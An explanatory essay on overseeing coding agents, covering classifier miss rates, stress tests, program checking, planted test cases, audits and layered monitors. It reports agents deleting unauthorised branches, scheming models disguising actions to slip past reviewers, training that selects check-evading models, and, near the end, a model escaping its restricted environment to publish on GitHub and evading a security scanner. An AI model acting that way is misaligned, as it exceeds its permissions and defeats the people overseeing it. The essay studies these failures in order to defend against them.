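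The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something. Of the 142 unauthorised ones, auto mode let through 115, a miss rate of 81.0%. It blocked 22 of the 111 authorised ones, a false-alarm rate of 19.8%. Auto mode doesn't send every kind of action to the classifier. On the 160 actions the classifier reviewed, the miss rate was 70.3% and the false-alarm rate was 31.9%.

The branch tasks are most like the programmer's case. On these tasks, auto mode let through 17 of 22 unauthorised actions, even though Anthropic gives a vague request to clean up branches as an example of what the classifier should catch. Across all four kinds of work, the agent completed about 42 of the 128 tasks safely in auto mode, compared with 38 without permission checks.

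Ji and colleagues say that the 81% isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17%. Anthropic's 52 cases came from ordinary work, while the stress test deliberately placed authorised and unauthorised targets next to each other. For example, a classifier that misses 5% of obvious overreaches and 80% of ambiguous ones would miss 17% overall if 16% of the cases were ambiguous, and 80% if all of them were. A developer using either figure needs to know how ambiguous their own users' requests are.

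The stress test has other limits. One kind of task, deleting stored files, accounts for 78 of the 115 misses. Claude Opus judged the actions, although a person who checked 50 of its judgements agreed with 44. The result also describes the April 2026 version of the classifier, and Anthropic has since given it more information, including the state of the repository before a command that could discard unsaved work. This addresses part of the problem, because a reviewer often can't determine whose branch a command would delete without information about the environment.

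Changing the targets from low-risk ones, such as local branches, to high-risk ones, such as branches on a server, made the classifier stricter but not much more accurate. Its miss rate fell from 88.1% to 74.7%, while its false alarm rate rose from 9.2% to 34.8%.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a later comparison, measured harmful outcomes instead of single decisions. Of 682 tasks from the SABER benchmark, 14.8% ended in harm with auto mode and 19.7% with no approval step. For 102 tasks in which the user asked the agent to run a program that did hidden damage, the figures were 62.7% and 71.6%. Auto mode also reduced the share of SABER tasks that the agent finished safely, from 57.4% to 44.0%.

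These results are weaker evidence about Anthropic's product than they may appear. Wu and colleagues kept auto mode's rules but ran the classifier on an OpenAI model and used a Chinese model, GLM-5.3-Flash, as the agent. The runs without approval used a different harness, which could account for part of the difference. The researchers were also presenting their own competing system, Caper.

Caper's results suggest that a reviewer needs to see what a command changes as well as the command itself. The same command can delete temporary files in one project and source code in another, depending on a file that it calls. Caper therefore runs each command in a sandbox, records what changed, and shows the record to a reviewing model before keeping or undoing the result. With the record, the model blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks and blocked 1.0% of harmless tasks that used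 identical commands, compared with 61.8% of the harmless tasks without the record. A person who reads only the command has the same problem and would probably benefit from the same record. The method works less well for branches on a shared server, because a sandbox can't undo a change made outside it.

Neither Ji and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues included human reviewers. This matters because the August trial tested attention, using commands that were dangerous whatever the user had meant, but the stress test depended on what the user had authorised. Users know that better than any classifier, so they might do much better on the stress test than 13.6%, provided they read the prompt. An experiment in which people supervised actions taken on their own ambiguous requests would show whether their knowledge makes up for their inattention.

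### Agents that mean harm

Most of these tests concern agents that try to help and go too far, or that misunderstand what a command will affect. Anthropic tuned its classifier to these two failures because it had real examples of them.

Some tests did involve an outside attacker. At Anthropic's request, Trajectory Labs tried 72 scenarios with planted instructions ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded on average against Claude models with no permission checks, so the classifier had almost nothing left to prevent. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% of attempts succeeded with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, which is better evidence that a reviewer helps. Willison wanted more independent confirmation before he would believe that Anthropic had solved the problem.

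Apollo Research came closer to testing an agent with bad intentions by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic used some of the attacks to strengthen the classifier, the classifier's miss rate across all of them fell from 12% to 7%. But people designed these attacks, rather than a model pursuing a goal of its own.

Trębacz and colleagues say Auto-review isn't a protection against scheming, in which a model strategically hides its intent. Such a model might make a request that looks harmless, or do its damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check actions. Anthropic, assessing cybersecurity incidents that its models caused during tests in 2026, writes that auto mode's safeguards would add a layer of defence that was missing in those incidents. This claim is an expectation, since auto mode wasn't in use at the time.

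A miss rate measured on honest mistakes doesn't apply to a model that chooses its actions based on how they will look to the reviewer. The same is true of the testers' miss rate, and people who approved clearly dangerous commands would be unlikely to stop ones a model had disguised as safe.

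## Who checks the monitor

When auto mode allows a command that deletes branches, the programmer relies on a classifier she can't inspect. Anthropic can tell her how the classifier did in tests, but somebody had to decide which test actions were harmful, and that judgement could be wrong too.

If the programmer may trust a monitor only after another monitor has checked it, she is never entitled to trust the first one. A third monitor would have to check the second, a fourth would have to check the third, and so on. Nobody can complete an endless series of checks.

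The argument wrongly assumes that only another monitor can give an overseer a reason to trust a monitor. If the monitor is a two-line rule, she can read it and see what it does. She can also test a monitor on a case whose answer she already knows. If she can do neither, she may have to rely on someone else's assessment, and then it matters what that person stands to gain.

### A monitor small enough to verify

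In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share a computer. A malicious user might write a program that took control of the operating system and read secret files. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) recommended building such computers around a "reference monitor". Whenever a program tries to use data, a device or another program, the reference monitor checks the attempt against a list of what the program's user may do, such as read or write a particular file.

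Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that does this checking:

- It must be tamper-proof, because a user who can alter it can remove the protection.
- It must check every attempt. If it exempts some programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same requirements.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

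A commercial computer of the time, the HIS 635, failed all three. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But the program had to call the operating system's supervisor for some essential functions, such as input and output, and the supervisor mostly ran with this confinement switched off. The supervisor therefore counted as part of the monitor. The supervisor and its supporting software had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to verify, and testers had already broken into the supervisor several times.

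Anderson didn't think a failed break-in would have shown that the system was secure. The result depends heavily on the testers' skill, so if they find no way in, the system's security is unknown.

Even a verified reference monitor can be trusted only if the hardware works, the computer has identified its users correctly, and somebody has filled in the table sensibly. Anderson also worried that the tools that turn a programmer's code into a running program could insert a hidden way around the checks, so he wanted people to certify these tools or check their output independently. The regress therefore continues for a few more steps, but through things that are simpler and change less often than the programs they protect against.

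A setting on the shared server that stops the agent's account from deleting branches comes close to meeting Anderson's requirements. Every deletion must pass through the server, and the agent can't change the setting if its account lacks permission. The programmer can read the setting in a few seconds, although the server software that enforces it is much larger. A setting that keeps every deleted branch for 30 days would have similar advantages and still let the agent tidy up. A rule that searches the agent's commands for particular words is weaker, because the agent can write the same deletion in more than one way. The programmer can tell from reading such a rule what it blocks, but not everything it lets through.

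A language model is far too large to meet the size requirement. It may have billions of weights, and nobody can work out how it will respond to every possible command. A developer can come closer to meeting the other two requirements. The harness could send every action to the model, though auto mode exempts file reads and edits inside the project. The developer can also keep the agent away from the monitor's settings, but this protects the monitor only partly if the agent writes some of the text that the monitor reads.

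The server setting can't detect whether a branch is old, which is why developers want a model. The setting enforces a decision a person has already made about what the agent may do.

### Checking an answer without working it out again

A developer who can't verify a program may still be able to verify its answers. Blum and Kannan (1995) developed this approach, known as program checking, in *Designing Programs that Check Their Work*. The checker is a second program that examines each answer as it arrives, and it may run the suspect program on other inputs to help it decide. According to Mori and Itoh's summary of the definition in *On Checkers, Self-Testers, and Self-Debuggers*, the checker must very probably accept the answers of a correct program (a low false-alarm rate) and very probably reject an incorrect answer (a low miss rate).

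A checker that recomputed the answer in the same way as the program would repeat the program's mistakes. Blum and Kannan avoid this by requiring the checker to run much faster than the program, not counting any calls it makes to the program. A checker with so little time can't redo the work, so it has to use a different method. A fresh instance that reviews the deletion has no such constraint and could apply the same mistaken 90-day rule as the agent.

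The standard example, which Freivalds devised in the late 1970s, checks the product of two matrices. A matrix is a square table of numbers, and a program claims that multiplying matrix A by matrix B gives matrix C. Instead of multiplying A by B, the checker does the following:

1. It tosses a coin for each column to make a random list r of zeros and ones.
2. It multiplies B by r, then multiplies A by the result, which gives A(Br).
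3. It multiplies C by r, which gives Cr.
4. It rejects C if the two results differ.

Let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the program returns 51 in place of 50. There are four possible lists, all equally likely:

| Random list r | A(Br) | Cr | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | error missed |
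| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | error missed |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | error caught |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | error caught |

The checker never rejects a correct product, because then A(Br) and Cr are always equal. Alexandrova and Lei (2013), in *CSE525*, a set of lecture notes, prove that it misses a wrong product at most half the time. Let D be the difference AB − C. If C is wrong, D has at least one entry d that isn't zero. The checker misses the error only if every row of D gives zero when multiplied by r. For the row that contains d, the result is

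d × (the entry of r in d's column) + (a sum that depends only on the other entries of r).

Suppose the checker tosses the coin for d's column last. The rest of the sum is already fixed, and the last toss adds either 0 or d to it. Since d isn't zero, at most one of these outcomes gives a total of zero, so the error shows up with probability at least one half.

Each round uses new coin tosses, so after k rounds the chance of missing an error is at most 1/2^k. After 20 rounds it is less than one in a million. Multiplying two matrices with 1,000 rows and columns by the ordinary method takes a billion multiplications. One round of the check takes three million, so 20 rounds take 60 million, or 6% as many.

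The limit on misses holds for every wrong product, even one designed to pass, provided that nobody could predict the coin tosses. The rounds are independent because the tosses are, whatever mistake the program made. Two language models, by contrast, may both miss the same action because it is hard for both of them. According to *Matrix Multiplication Verification Using Coding Theory* (Bennett, Gajulapalli and colleagues, 2024), checking a product without randomness, and still faster than by multiplying, is a long-standing challenge. The paper's own methods cover cases in which only a few entries are wrong.

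Freivalds' check needs an exact definition of a right answer, and no equation defines whether a colleague still needs a branch. Some of the agent's work does have an exact definition. A short program could confirm, without repeating the agent's search of the repository, that nobody had changed the listed branches in the last 90 days. That would catch a branch the agent had listed by accident, but not the mistake of treating 90 days without changes as a sign that nobody needs the branch.

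### A simple guard for a complex system

A simple monitor can also make up for some of the faults of a complex system that nobody can verify. The British nuclear power station Sizewell B has two systems that can shut down its reactor. The main one contains about 100,000 lines of software, so its engineers claimed only that it would fail in at most one in 1,000 emergencies, not that it was free of faults. The backup is hard-wired and much simpler, and one might plausibly claim that it has no design faults.

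Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, call the two systems channels. They show that the probability that both fail in the same emergency is at most

P(complex channel fails) × P(simple channel is imperfect).

The simple channel is "imperfect" if it would fail in at least one emergency. If the complex channel fails in one emergency in 1,000, and the simple channel has a 1% chance of being imperfect, both fail in at most one emergency in 100,000.

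This multiplication differs from the one that Knight and Leveson's experiment discredited because it uses the probability that the simple channel contains a fault, not the probability that it fails in a given emergency. Whether the channel contains a fault doesn't change from one emergency to the next, so learning that it does would tell engineers nothing about whether the complex channel will fail in the next one. Littlewood and Rushby then assume the worst case, in which a faulty simple channel fails every time the complex one does. No correlation between the failures could be worse than that, so they don't need to know how large the correlation is.

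The argument assumes the two probabilities are known, but assessors have to estimate them. If the complex channel fails in testing, the assessors may suspect that the designers misunderstood what both channels had to do. Littlewood and Rushby therefore suggest adding a separate probability for causes of failure that the channels share. If this probability is one in 100,000, the limit in the example doubles to about two in 100,000. Improving the channels can't reduce the total below this added probability.

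An incident on an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in February 2005 shows how a shared fault can defeat a separate monitor. Two engines stopped because the tanks that fed them were empty, although the aircraft had plenty of fuel in other tanks. Two computers controlled the pumps, and the system used whichever one it rated as healthier. That computer gave the right commands, but a fault prevented it from sending them. Another component measured the fuel levels independently and could warn the crew when they were low. The flight warning computer ignored its warnings unless both control computers had failed, and it didn't count them as failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers wanted to avoid false alarms. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam.

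This method can't show that adding a language-model monitor reduces failures. The monitor has missed harmful actions in tests, so the probability that it is imperfect is 1, and the limit on the rate of joint failures is the agent's own failure rate. The monitor may still catch most of the agent's errors.

A fixed rule can do better if the failure it guards against is narrow enough. Littlewood and Rushby define perfection as the absence of critical failures, not as doing everything users might want. The server setting could be perfect in this sense if the critical failure is "the agent deletes a branch on the server", but it would also block every deletion the programmer wanted. Littlewood and Rushby calculate such false alarms separately because their formula for missed emergencies doesn't include them.

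### Secretly planted errors

Most of what an agent's monitor judges is too vague for a fixed rule or an exact check. The developer can instead test the monitor by planting cases with known answers.

Rahman (2012), in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, studied this method as the economic problem of how to pay someone to monitor when monitoring takes effort and only the monitor knows what they found. A working paper with the same title, Rahman (2010), introduces the problem with the example of a restaurant where Ann hires Bob to count the money in the till each night and tell her if it doesn't match the bills. If she pays him a bonus for reporting a mismatch, he can report one without counting. A bonus for reporting no mismatch has the same flaw, and if she pays him the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to count.

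Ann solves this by taking some money from the till on some nights without telling Bob. On those nights she pays him only if he reports a mismatch, and on the other nights only if he doesn't. He now has to count the money to know which report will earn his wage. Ann doesn't need anyone to watch Bob, because she already knows what he should find.

The same idea works when a monitor watches another worker. The owner usually tells the worker to work but occasionally, in secret, tells him to shirk, and pays the monitor only if his report matches the instruction. Suppose the owner asks for shirking 10% of the time, and the monitor values the effort of watching at one unit of pay. The owner pays the monitor 1/0.9, or about 1.11, for correctly reporting work and 1/0.1, or 10, for correctly reporting shirking. If the monitor watches, he earns 2 on average, which leaves 1 after subtracting his effort.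 If he doesn't watch and always reports "work", he also earns 1 on average (0.9 × 1.11), and the same is true if he always reports "shirking" (0.1 × 10). Guessing is therefore no better for him than watching, and slightly higher pay would make watching the better choice.

Rahman also considers monitors who cut corners in ways that such a contract can't detect. If no behaviour by the workers could reveal the difference between cutting a corner and monitoring properly, then a monitor who cuts it detects the workers' faults just as well, and the owner can allow it. The monitor might then cut a further corner, which could start another regress. Rahman shows that this regress ends under reasonable assumptions, for example if everyone has only finitely many choices.

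The contract depends on keeping the instruction secret from the monitor. If the worker tells him about it, neither has to make any effort. The payments also grow as the planted cases become rarer. If the worker shirks only once in 1,000 times, the owner would have to pay the monitor 1,000 units for correctly reporting it. The owner also loses some work each time the worker shirks, though Rahman points out that she could ask the worker to do something harmless instead, such as wearing socks of a different colour.

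Many organisations already use planted cases. Rahman's examples include airport security, where screeners see images of bombs superimposed on their X-ray screens, and police departments that left wallets of marked money near patrol officers to see if they would hand them in. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, mixes images of known quality into those that workers assess. The August trial of permission prompts used the same method on software testers.

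A developer can also test a reviewing model with planted commands. The harness inserts a dangerous command into a real session, records the reviewer's verdict and discards the command. The reviewer must not be able to tell planted commands from real ones, which is harder to ensure if it shares a context with the agent. Planted commands can't measure a model's leniency towards its own work, since the model didn't produce them.

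A model with fixed weights has no wage to earn or effort to save, so the planted cases measure its performance but don't improve it. If the developer also trains the model on these cases, the developer needs separate ones to measure it. For example, auto mode's classifier improved on Apollo Research's attacks, but Anthropic had used some of those attacks to strengthen it, so its miss rate on unfamiliar attacks may have fallen less.

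### How many planted cases a developer needs

A monitor with a miss rate of m has a (1 − m)^n chance of catching all n planted errors. If it misses 5% of errors, its chance of catching all 59 is 0.95^59, just under 5%. So if a monitor does catch all 59, the developer can say with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below 5%. For low miss rates, showing with the same confidence that the rate is below m takes about 3/m planted errors, all of them caught.

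The developer needs more cases if the monitor misses any:

| Miss rate to rule out | Cases needed if the monitor misses none | If it misses one | If it misses two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% or more | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% or more | 299 | 473 | 628 |

A developer who tests a monitor on only the minimum of 59 errors will often reject a good one, because a monitor with a true miss rate of 2% has only a 30% chance of catching them all. Even a perfect score on 52 cases, the number Anthropic had, would not rule out a miss rate of 5%.

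These numbers apply only if the planted errors are a random sample of the errors the monitor will meet. Littlewood and Rushby set the same condition for testing safety systems, where each kind of case has to appear as often as it does in real use. They also require a sound way to tell right results from wrong ones. They consider such testing feasible for failure rates down to about one in 10,000. By the calculation above, showing a rate that low would take about 30,000 tests without a failure.

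The hard part of testing an agent's monitor is building the sample. A developer can quickly invent 299 obviously destructive commands, but a monitor that stops them all may still approve an ambiguous clean-up that deletes branches a colleague is using. Ambiguous cases take longer to plant because somebody has to set up a repository, decide what the user has authorised and make sure that decision is right. This brings back a small version of the regress, because the person who plants an ambiguous deletion could be wrong about whether it is harmful, whereas Ann knows whether she took the money.

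The developer also needs to plant harmless commands that look suspicious, because otherwise a monitor that blocks everything will get a perfect score. Ann's contract already penalizes false alarms, since Bob loses his wage if he reports a mismatch on a night when she took nothing.

Planting dangerous commands can reduce human overseers' misses as well as measure them, because it makes danger less rare. In the earlier bell-curve example, if the employer plants enough to raise the share of dangerous commands from one in 1,000 to one in 50, the reviewer's miss rate falls from 79% to 42%. She also stops about 0.3% of harmless commands, up from less than 0.01%. The improvement would probably disappear if she learned to recognise the planted commands or if her employer stopped planting them.

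### Who runs the tests

A developer that tests its own monitor chooses the cases, sets the pass mark and decides whether to publish the result. It also wants to sell the product. People who have less to gain from a good result can make some of these decisions instead.

The nearest people who could check the monitor may work for the developer. Schuett (2023), in *AGI labs need an internal audit function*, argues that companies trying to build AI as capable as people across a wide range of tasks should have an internal audit team that continually assesses how well the company manages risk. The team reports directly to the board of directors, and senior managers can't interfere with its work. Schuett gives the example of a head of research who plays down the dangers of a new model because releasing it would help their career. Under his proposal, the chief risk officer tells the board how large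 the risks are, and the head of internal audit advises the board on how far to trust that assessment.

For a coding agent, an internal auditor might ask why the team tested its classifier on those 52 actions and whether anyone looked for harmful actions that employees had missed. The auditor could also check that nobody had used the monitor's verdicts to train the agent.

Internal auditors share an employer with the people they audit, and usually a workplace and a culture. Schuett sees this closeness as partly an advantage, because insiders can see sensitive projects and informal habits that a company might hide from outsiders. But if the whole company underestimates a danger, its auditors may well underestimate it too. The board that receives their findings may also want the product released. Schuett admits that there is little empirical evidence for the benefits of internal audit and that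 much depends on the auditors' ability and willingness to find problems. In 2023 he found no public sign that OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic had an internal audit team, although most large public companies did.

Outside auditors don't work for the developer, but they typically visit at intervals and see less than internal auditors. Schuett recommends having both. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to try an arrangement between the two, in which outside evaluators work inside their companies. These evaluators don't depend on the developer for a career, and they can examine the monitoring system itself, not just its published results. But under the agreements OpenAI has since signed, OpenAI still selected the organisations, and what they can see depends on the assessment. Evaluators may also come to share the developer's assumptions as they work alongside its staff. A monitor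 that reads the agent's reasoning faces the same trade-off, since it learns more but becomes easier for the agent to persuade.

A developer can end a voluntary arrangement when the findings become inconvenient. An audit law like Illinois's can make that harder by imposing a legal duty, but it doesn't automatically make the auditor independent. If the developer chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor has a financial reason to report favorable findings.

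An auditor also needs a standard to audit against. An accountant can compare a company's books with accounting rules, but no comparable rule sets a maximum miss rate for a coding agent's monitor. Without one, a developer could pass an audit by following its own testing procedure, even if that procedure used only easy cases. If the auditor had to plant some cases of its own and keep them secret from the developer until the test was over, the audit would produce a result that doesn't depend on the developer's choices.

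Outsiders can do some of this without being invited by the developer, as Ji and colleagues did in their stress test of auto mode. Their judge was another Anthropic model, so the test was not fully independent of the developer. But they had fixed in advance what each request authorised, so a person could check the judge's verdicts against those rules. Anyone who doubts the result can repeat the test with different requests and a different judge.

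## Layered checks built from fallible monitors

A developer who has measured how much a monitor misses will usually want another check behind it. Each check, or layer, is meant to catch what the others miss. But a second layer may catch almost nothing that the first missed, and it can even make the first less effective.

Engineers in the chemical industry have to decide which safeguards deserve credit when they calculate the risk that a tank will overflow or a reactor explode. They count a safeguard as an independent layer of protection only if it passes four tests:

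- It is specific, which means that it exists to prevent one particular harmful event.
- It is independent, so it still works when the other layers have failed, whatever started the trouble.
- It is dependable, and engineers can estimate how often it fails. A common minimum is a tenfold cut in risk, which for a monitor means a miss rate of at most 10%.
- It is auditable, so people can test it regularly and confirm that it still works.

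A server setting that keeps deleted branches for 30 days could pass all four. A permission prompt does badly on every one. It covers all kinds of commands, and the programmer often knows only what the agent tells her. The testers in Anthropic's August trial missed 86.4% of the dangerous commands, and the log doesn't show whether anyone read the prompt. Auto mode's classifier falls between the two. A developer can audit it with planted commands, but it missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the trial and far more in the stress test with ambiguous requests.

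A safeguard that fails these tests may still prevent some harm. Chemical engineers keep such safeguards but leave them out of their risk calculations, which seems the right way to treat permission prompts too.

### The Swiss cheese model

The psychologist James Reason pictured an organisation's defences as slices of Swiss cheese in a row. Every slice has holes, which open, close and move. An accident happens when holes in all the slices line up and a hazard passes through. Some holes are active failures, such as a driver looking at her phone. Others are latent conditions, which managers or designers created long before the accident.

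*Perspectives on Human Error*, which draws on Reason's work, makes a related distinction between the "sharp end" of a system, where people do the work, and the "blunt end," where administrators, regulators and suppliers control the resources and constraints those people work under. In the Tempe crash, the driver was at the sharp end, and the decision to remove the second operator came from the blunt end.

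The Swiss cheese model is useful because it draws attention away from the last person who made a mistake. But it doesn't specify what a hole is, how large it is or why the holes line up, so people can fit it to any accident afterwards but can't use it to predict how often accidents will happen. It also suggests that the holes in each layer are independent. Monitors trained on the same data may have holes in the same places, in which case ten of them would stop little more than one. The model also leaves out false alarms and the ways layers affect each other. For example, a programmer who knows that a classifier has checked a command may stop reading it.

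### Two ways to combine monitors

Suppose two monitors have miss rates m₁ and m₂ and false-alarm rates f₁ and f₂, and their errors are independent. If either monitor can block an action, a harmful action gets through only when both miss it:

misses = m₁m₂, false alarms = f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂.

In the other arrangement, the second monitor sees only what the first one flags and can release it. The system then stops a harmful action only when both monitors object:

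misses = m₁ + m₂ − m₁m₂, false alarms = f₁f₂.

The trial's figures show how different the two arrangements are. The trial didn't measure false alarms, so the last column uses the classifier's 0.4% false-alarm rate from Anthropic's March test. For the person, it uses the 3% of permission prompts that users reject, nearly all of which are presumably harmless.

| Arrangement | Misses if errors are independent | Misses in the trial | False alarms if errors are independent |
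|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 11.0% | 11.0% | 0.4% |
| Person alone | 86.4% | 86.4% | 3% |
| Either can block | 9.5% | 10.4% | 3.4% |
| Person can release what the classifier flags | 87.9% | 87.0% | 0.01% |

Manually approving every action in addition to using the classifier would have reduced misses from 11.0% to 10.4% and multiplied false alarms by about eight. The two sets of misses were only weakly correlated, at about 0.09, but this removed more than half of the small benefit that independence would have brought. If one command in 1,000 is harmful, a person who performed like the testers would read about 175,000 commands for each extra harmful one they stopped, which would take more than 240 hours at five seconds a command.

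A more attentive person would catch more threats but also block more harmless commands. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports on an online game in which players judged commands. They did much better than the testers, but they blocked a harmless command for clearing old build output 45% of the time. The game was informal and its players were looking for threats, so neither their detection rate nor their false alarm rate would carry over to ordinary work.

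The last row of the table understates how well people would review flagged commands. The testers saw the dangerous command as one more routine prompt, while a reviewer would know that the classifier had flagged it. If the reviewer wrongly released 10% of the harmful commands that the classifier had flagged, the miss rate would be about 20%, still nearly twice the classifier's own. Auto mode's second stage also reviews only flagged actions, which is why it removed most of the false alarms but increased the misses. A person who reviews only flagged cases cannot catch a harmful action that the first monitor allowed.

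### Where to spend a person's time

Suppose a team's agents take 100,000 actions a week across 1,000 tasks, and 100 of the actions are harmful. A classifier with the error rates above flags about 489 actions, 400 of them harmless, and misses 11 harmful ones. The team can spare one person for about eight hours a week.

If she spends a minute on each flag, she can release up to 400 harmless actions, but she catches none of the 11 harmful ones. Releasing the harmless ones still matters to people waiting for their agents, since Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto included a classifier denial.

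If she spends the same hours on a random sample of the allowed actions, she reads 489 out of about 99,500. Even a perfect reader would find one of the missed actions only about every 18 weeks. She would do much better by sampling actions where mistakes do the most harm. Suppose 1,000 of the allowed actions delete or publish something outside the project, and these include eight of the 11 harmful ones. If she read 489 of these, she would find about four harmful actions a week, although usually after the damage was done.

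She could also read plans before the work starts. At two minutes each, she can read 244 of the 1,000 plans, and those tasks contain about 2.7 of the 11 missed actions. If half of these mistakes are visible in the plans and she notices half of the visible ones, she prevents about 0.7 missed actions a week, twelve times as many as the random sample finds after the fact.

These proportions are invented, and vague plans could eliminate the benefit. The ranking also changes if the user reads her own plan, because she knows what she wanted and doesn't use any of the team's eight hours. A sensible team would probably spend most of its time on consequential actions, keep the review of flags short, and reserve an hour for random samples, which may contain kinds of harm that nobody thought to look for.

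### How layers weaken one another

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear facilities. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that adding guards could make the facilities less secure for three reasons. The guards may fail together, for instance if one is working with the attackers. Each guard may make less effort because others are on duty, which he called social shirking. And an organisation that feels well protected may take more risks, which he called overcompensation.

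Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, tested how far the argument depends on its numbers. In Sagan's example of shirking, one guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. If n guards are each effective with probability e, at least one of them succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ.

Two guards together are then 84% effective, five are 56% effective, and six are useless. Bunn changed one assumption, so that each new guard reduces the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current value. Effectiveness then peaks at about 92% with five guards and declines slowly. If the reduction is 5%, five guards are 99% effective.

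Bunn pointed out that nobody knew which curve was right. Some effects also favor larger forces. A larger force has enough people to require two at critical tasks, and guards who expect to win are less likely to run away. Bunn wanted to settle the question with mock attacks on forces of different sizes, but he warned that guards who know about an exercise may shirk less than usual. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) later used a simulated security system and found support for two of Sagan's three reasons. Shared failures could make extra guards counterproductive, and shirking made this worse, but overcompensation alone didn't make the system backfire.

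A reviewing model has no effort to save, so shirking is mainly a problem for the people around it. The best evidence on shirking comes from the two-person crews in Skitka's flight simulator. Theory allowed for crews making more effort or less, because people often work harder when others are present but make less effort when they share responsibility. Skitka cites an earlier experiment in which people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors at detecting brief flashes as people working alone.

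*Automation bias and errors* (Skitka et al., 2000) reports that two-person crews missed an average of 1.85 of the six events that the computer failed to announce. They would have missed about 0.6 if both members had watched as carefully as a person alone and missed events independently. Crews were also just as likely as individuals to follow wrong instructions. The second member also had arithmetic to do, which may have contributed to the misses, but employers rarely pay a second reviewer only to review.

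Overcompensation is easy to imagine with coding agents, although it played a small role in Ghaffarzadegan's simulation. If a new classifier halves the share of harmful actions that get through, and users respond by giving agents three times as many risky tasks, 50% more harmful actions will get through.

People also switch off layers that annoy them. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. If a developer adds a prompt to catch one more dangerous command in 1,000, users may turn off the other prompts as well.

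### Three levels in an engine controller

Carmakers have long built layered monitoring out of parts that can fail. In most modern cars, sensors measure the accelerator pedal's position, and a computer decides how far to open the throttle, which lets air into the engine. A fault could make the car accelerate by itself. To prevent this, German manufacturers agreed on a standard three-level design called the E-Gas monitoring concept.

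Level 1 runs the engine. It converts the pedal's position into a torque, or turning force, and sets the air, fuel and ignition to produce it. It also checks the sensors, for example by comparing the readings from two separate sensors on the pedal.

Level 2 is a monitor on the same chip. It works out the most torque the driver could be asking for, estimates how much the engine is producing, and compares the two. It does this without repeating level 1's calculations. If the engine produces too much torque for longer than a set time, level 2 limits its power.

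Levels 1 and 2 use the same processor and memory, so a single hardware fault could corrupt both. Level 3 therefore adds a separate chip that has no information about driving. It regularly sends the main chip a small calculation that exercises the parts of the processor level 2 depends on, then checks that the answer is right and arrives on time. After repeated wrong or late answers, the separate chip cuts power to the throttle motor, and springs return the throttle to a position that allows little more than idling. The main chip occasionally sends a deliberately wrong answer to confirm that the separate chip detects it.

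This arrangement ends the chain of monitors at a separate chip simple enough for engineers to test thoroughly. But that chip can only check whether the monitor is working, not whether the torque limit is right. If engineers set the limit too high, the car could accelerate even with levels 2 and 3 working perfectly.

An agent's harness could test its reviewing model in a similar way, by regularly sending it planted commands with known answers and holding back every deletion if the verdicts were wrong or late. This would detect a reviewer that had crashed or lost its instructions. It wouldn't detect one that was wrong about which branches count as old, because nobody can define that as exactly as a torque limit.

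### Bumpers

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* applies layered checks to a model's training rather than to its individual actions. It argues that developers of future systems about as capable as human experts probably won't understand alignment well enough to know in advance that a training method works. They should therefore build "many largely-independent lines of defense" to detect a misaligned model, one whose aims conflict with its developers' intentions.

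When a check finds warning signs, the developer looks for the cause, goes back to an earlier point in training and tries again. The checks include examining the model's internal states, provoking it in tests and monitoring it after release. According to the essay, none of these is reliable alone, but about six good ones together should catch any dangerous model at that level of ability.

How much layering helps depends on whether the checks are "largely-independent". Six checks that each miss half of all misaligned models would together miss one in 64, or 1.6%, if their misses were independent. A weakness shared by all six would limit how low that rate could go, as a shared source of error does for a group of voters.

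The essay also warns that repetition weakens the checks, because a developer who keeps retraining until a model passes may end up selecting one that evades them. How much to worry depends partly on how often training produces a misaligned model. Call that share q, let m be the combined miss rate, and suppose that aligned models always pass. The earlier formula for the risk that remains after an approval then becomes

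qm / (qm + 1 − q).

With a miss rate of one in 64, the chance that a model that passes is misaligned is about 1.5% if half of all attempts produce a misaligned model, but 61% if 99% do. A long series of failures before the first pass therefore makes it more likely that the passing model is misaligned, even if the checks are as good as ever. If training has also taught models to evade the checks, the miss rate rises and the chance is higher still.

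The essay proposes looking for shared weaknesses by having researchers who know all the checks try to build a misaligned model that survives them. Success would show that the checks are inadequate, but failure would be weaker evidence that they are adequate, since the researchers would have tried only some of the possible misaligned models. The essay predicts that the whole approach will become less reliable once models reason much better than people.

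### Watching sequences of actions

Most of the monitors discussed so far judge one action at a time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains why this isn't enough for agents that work for hours or days. It describes a model built for very long tasks, which the company had made available to some employees. In one test, the model had instructions to post its results only to Slack, an internal messaging service, but it spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment and then published them on GitHub. In another case, it got past a security scanner through a series of steps that could each look acceptable alone.

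OpenAI paused access and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence so far. This monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

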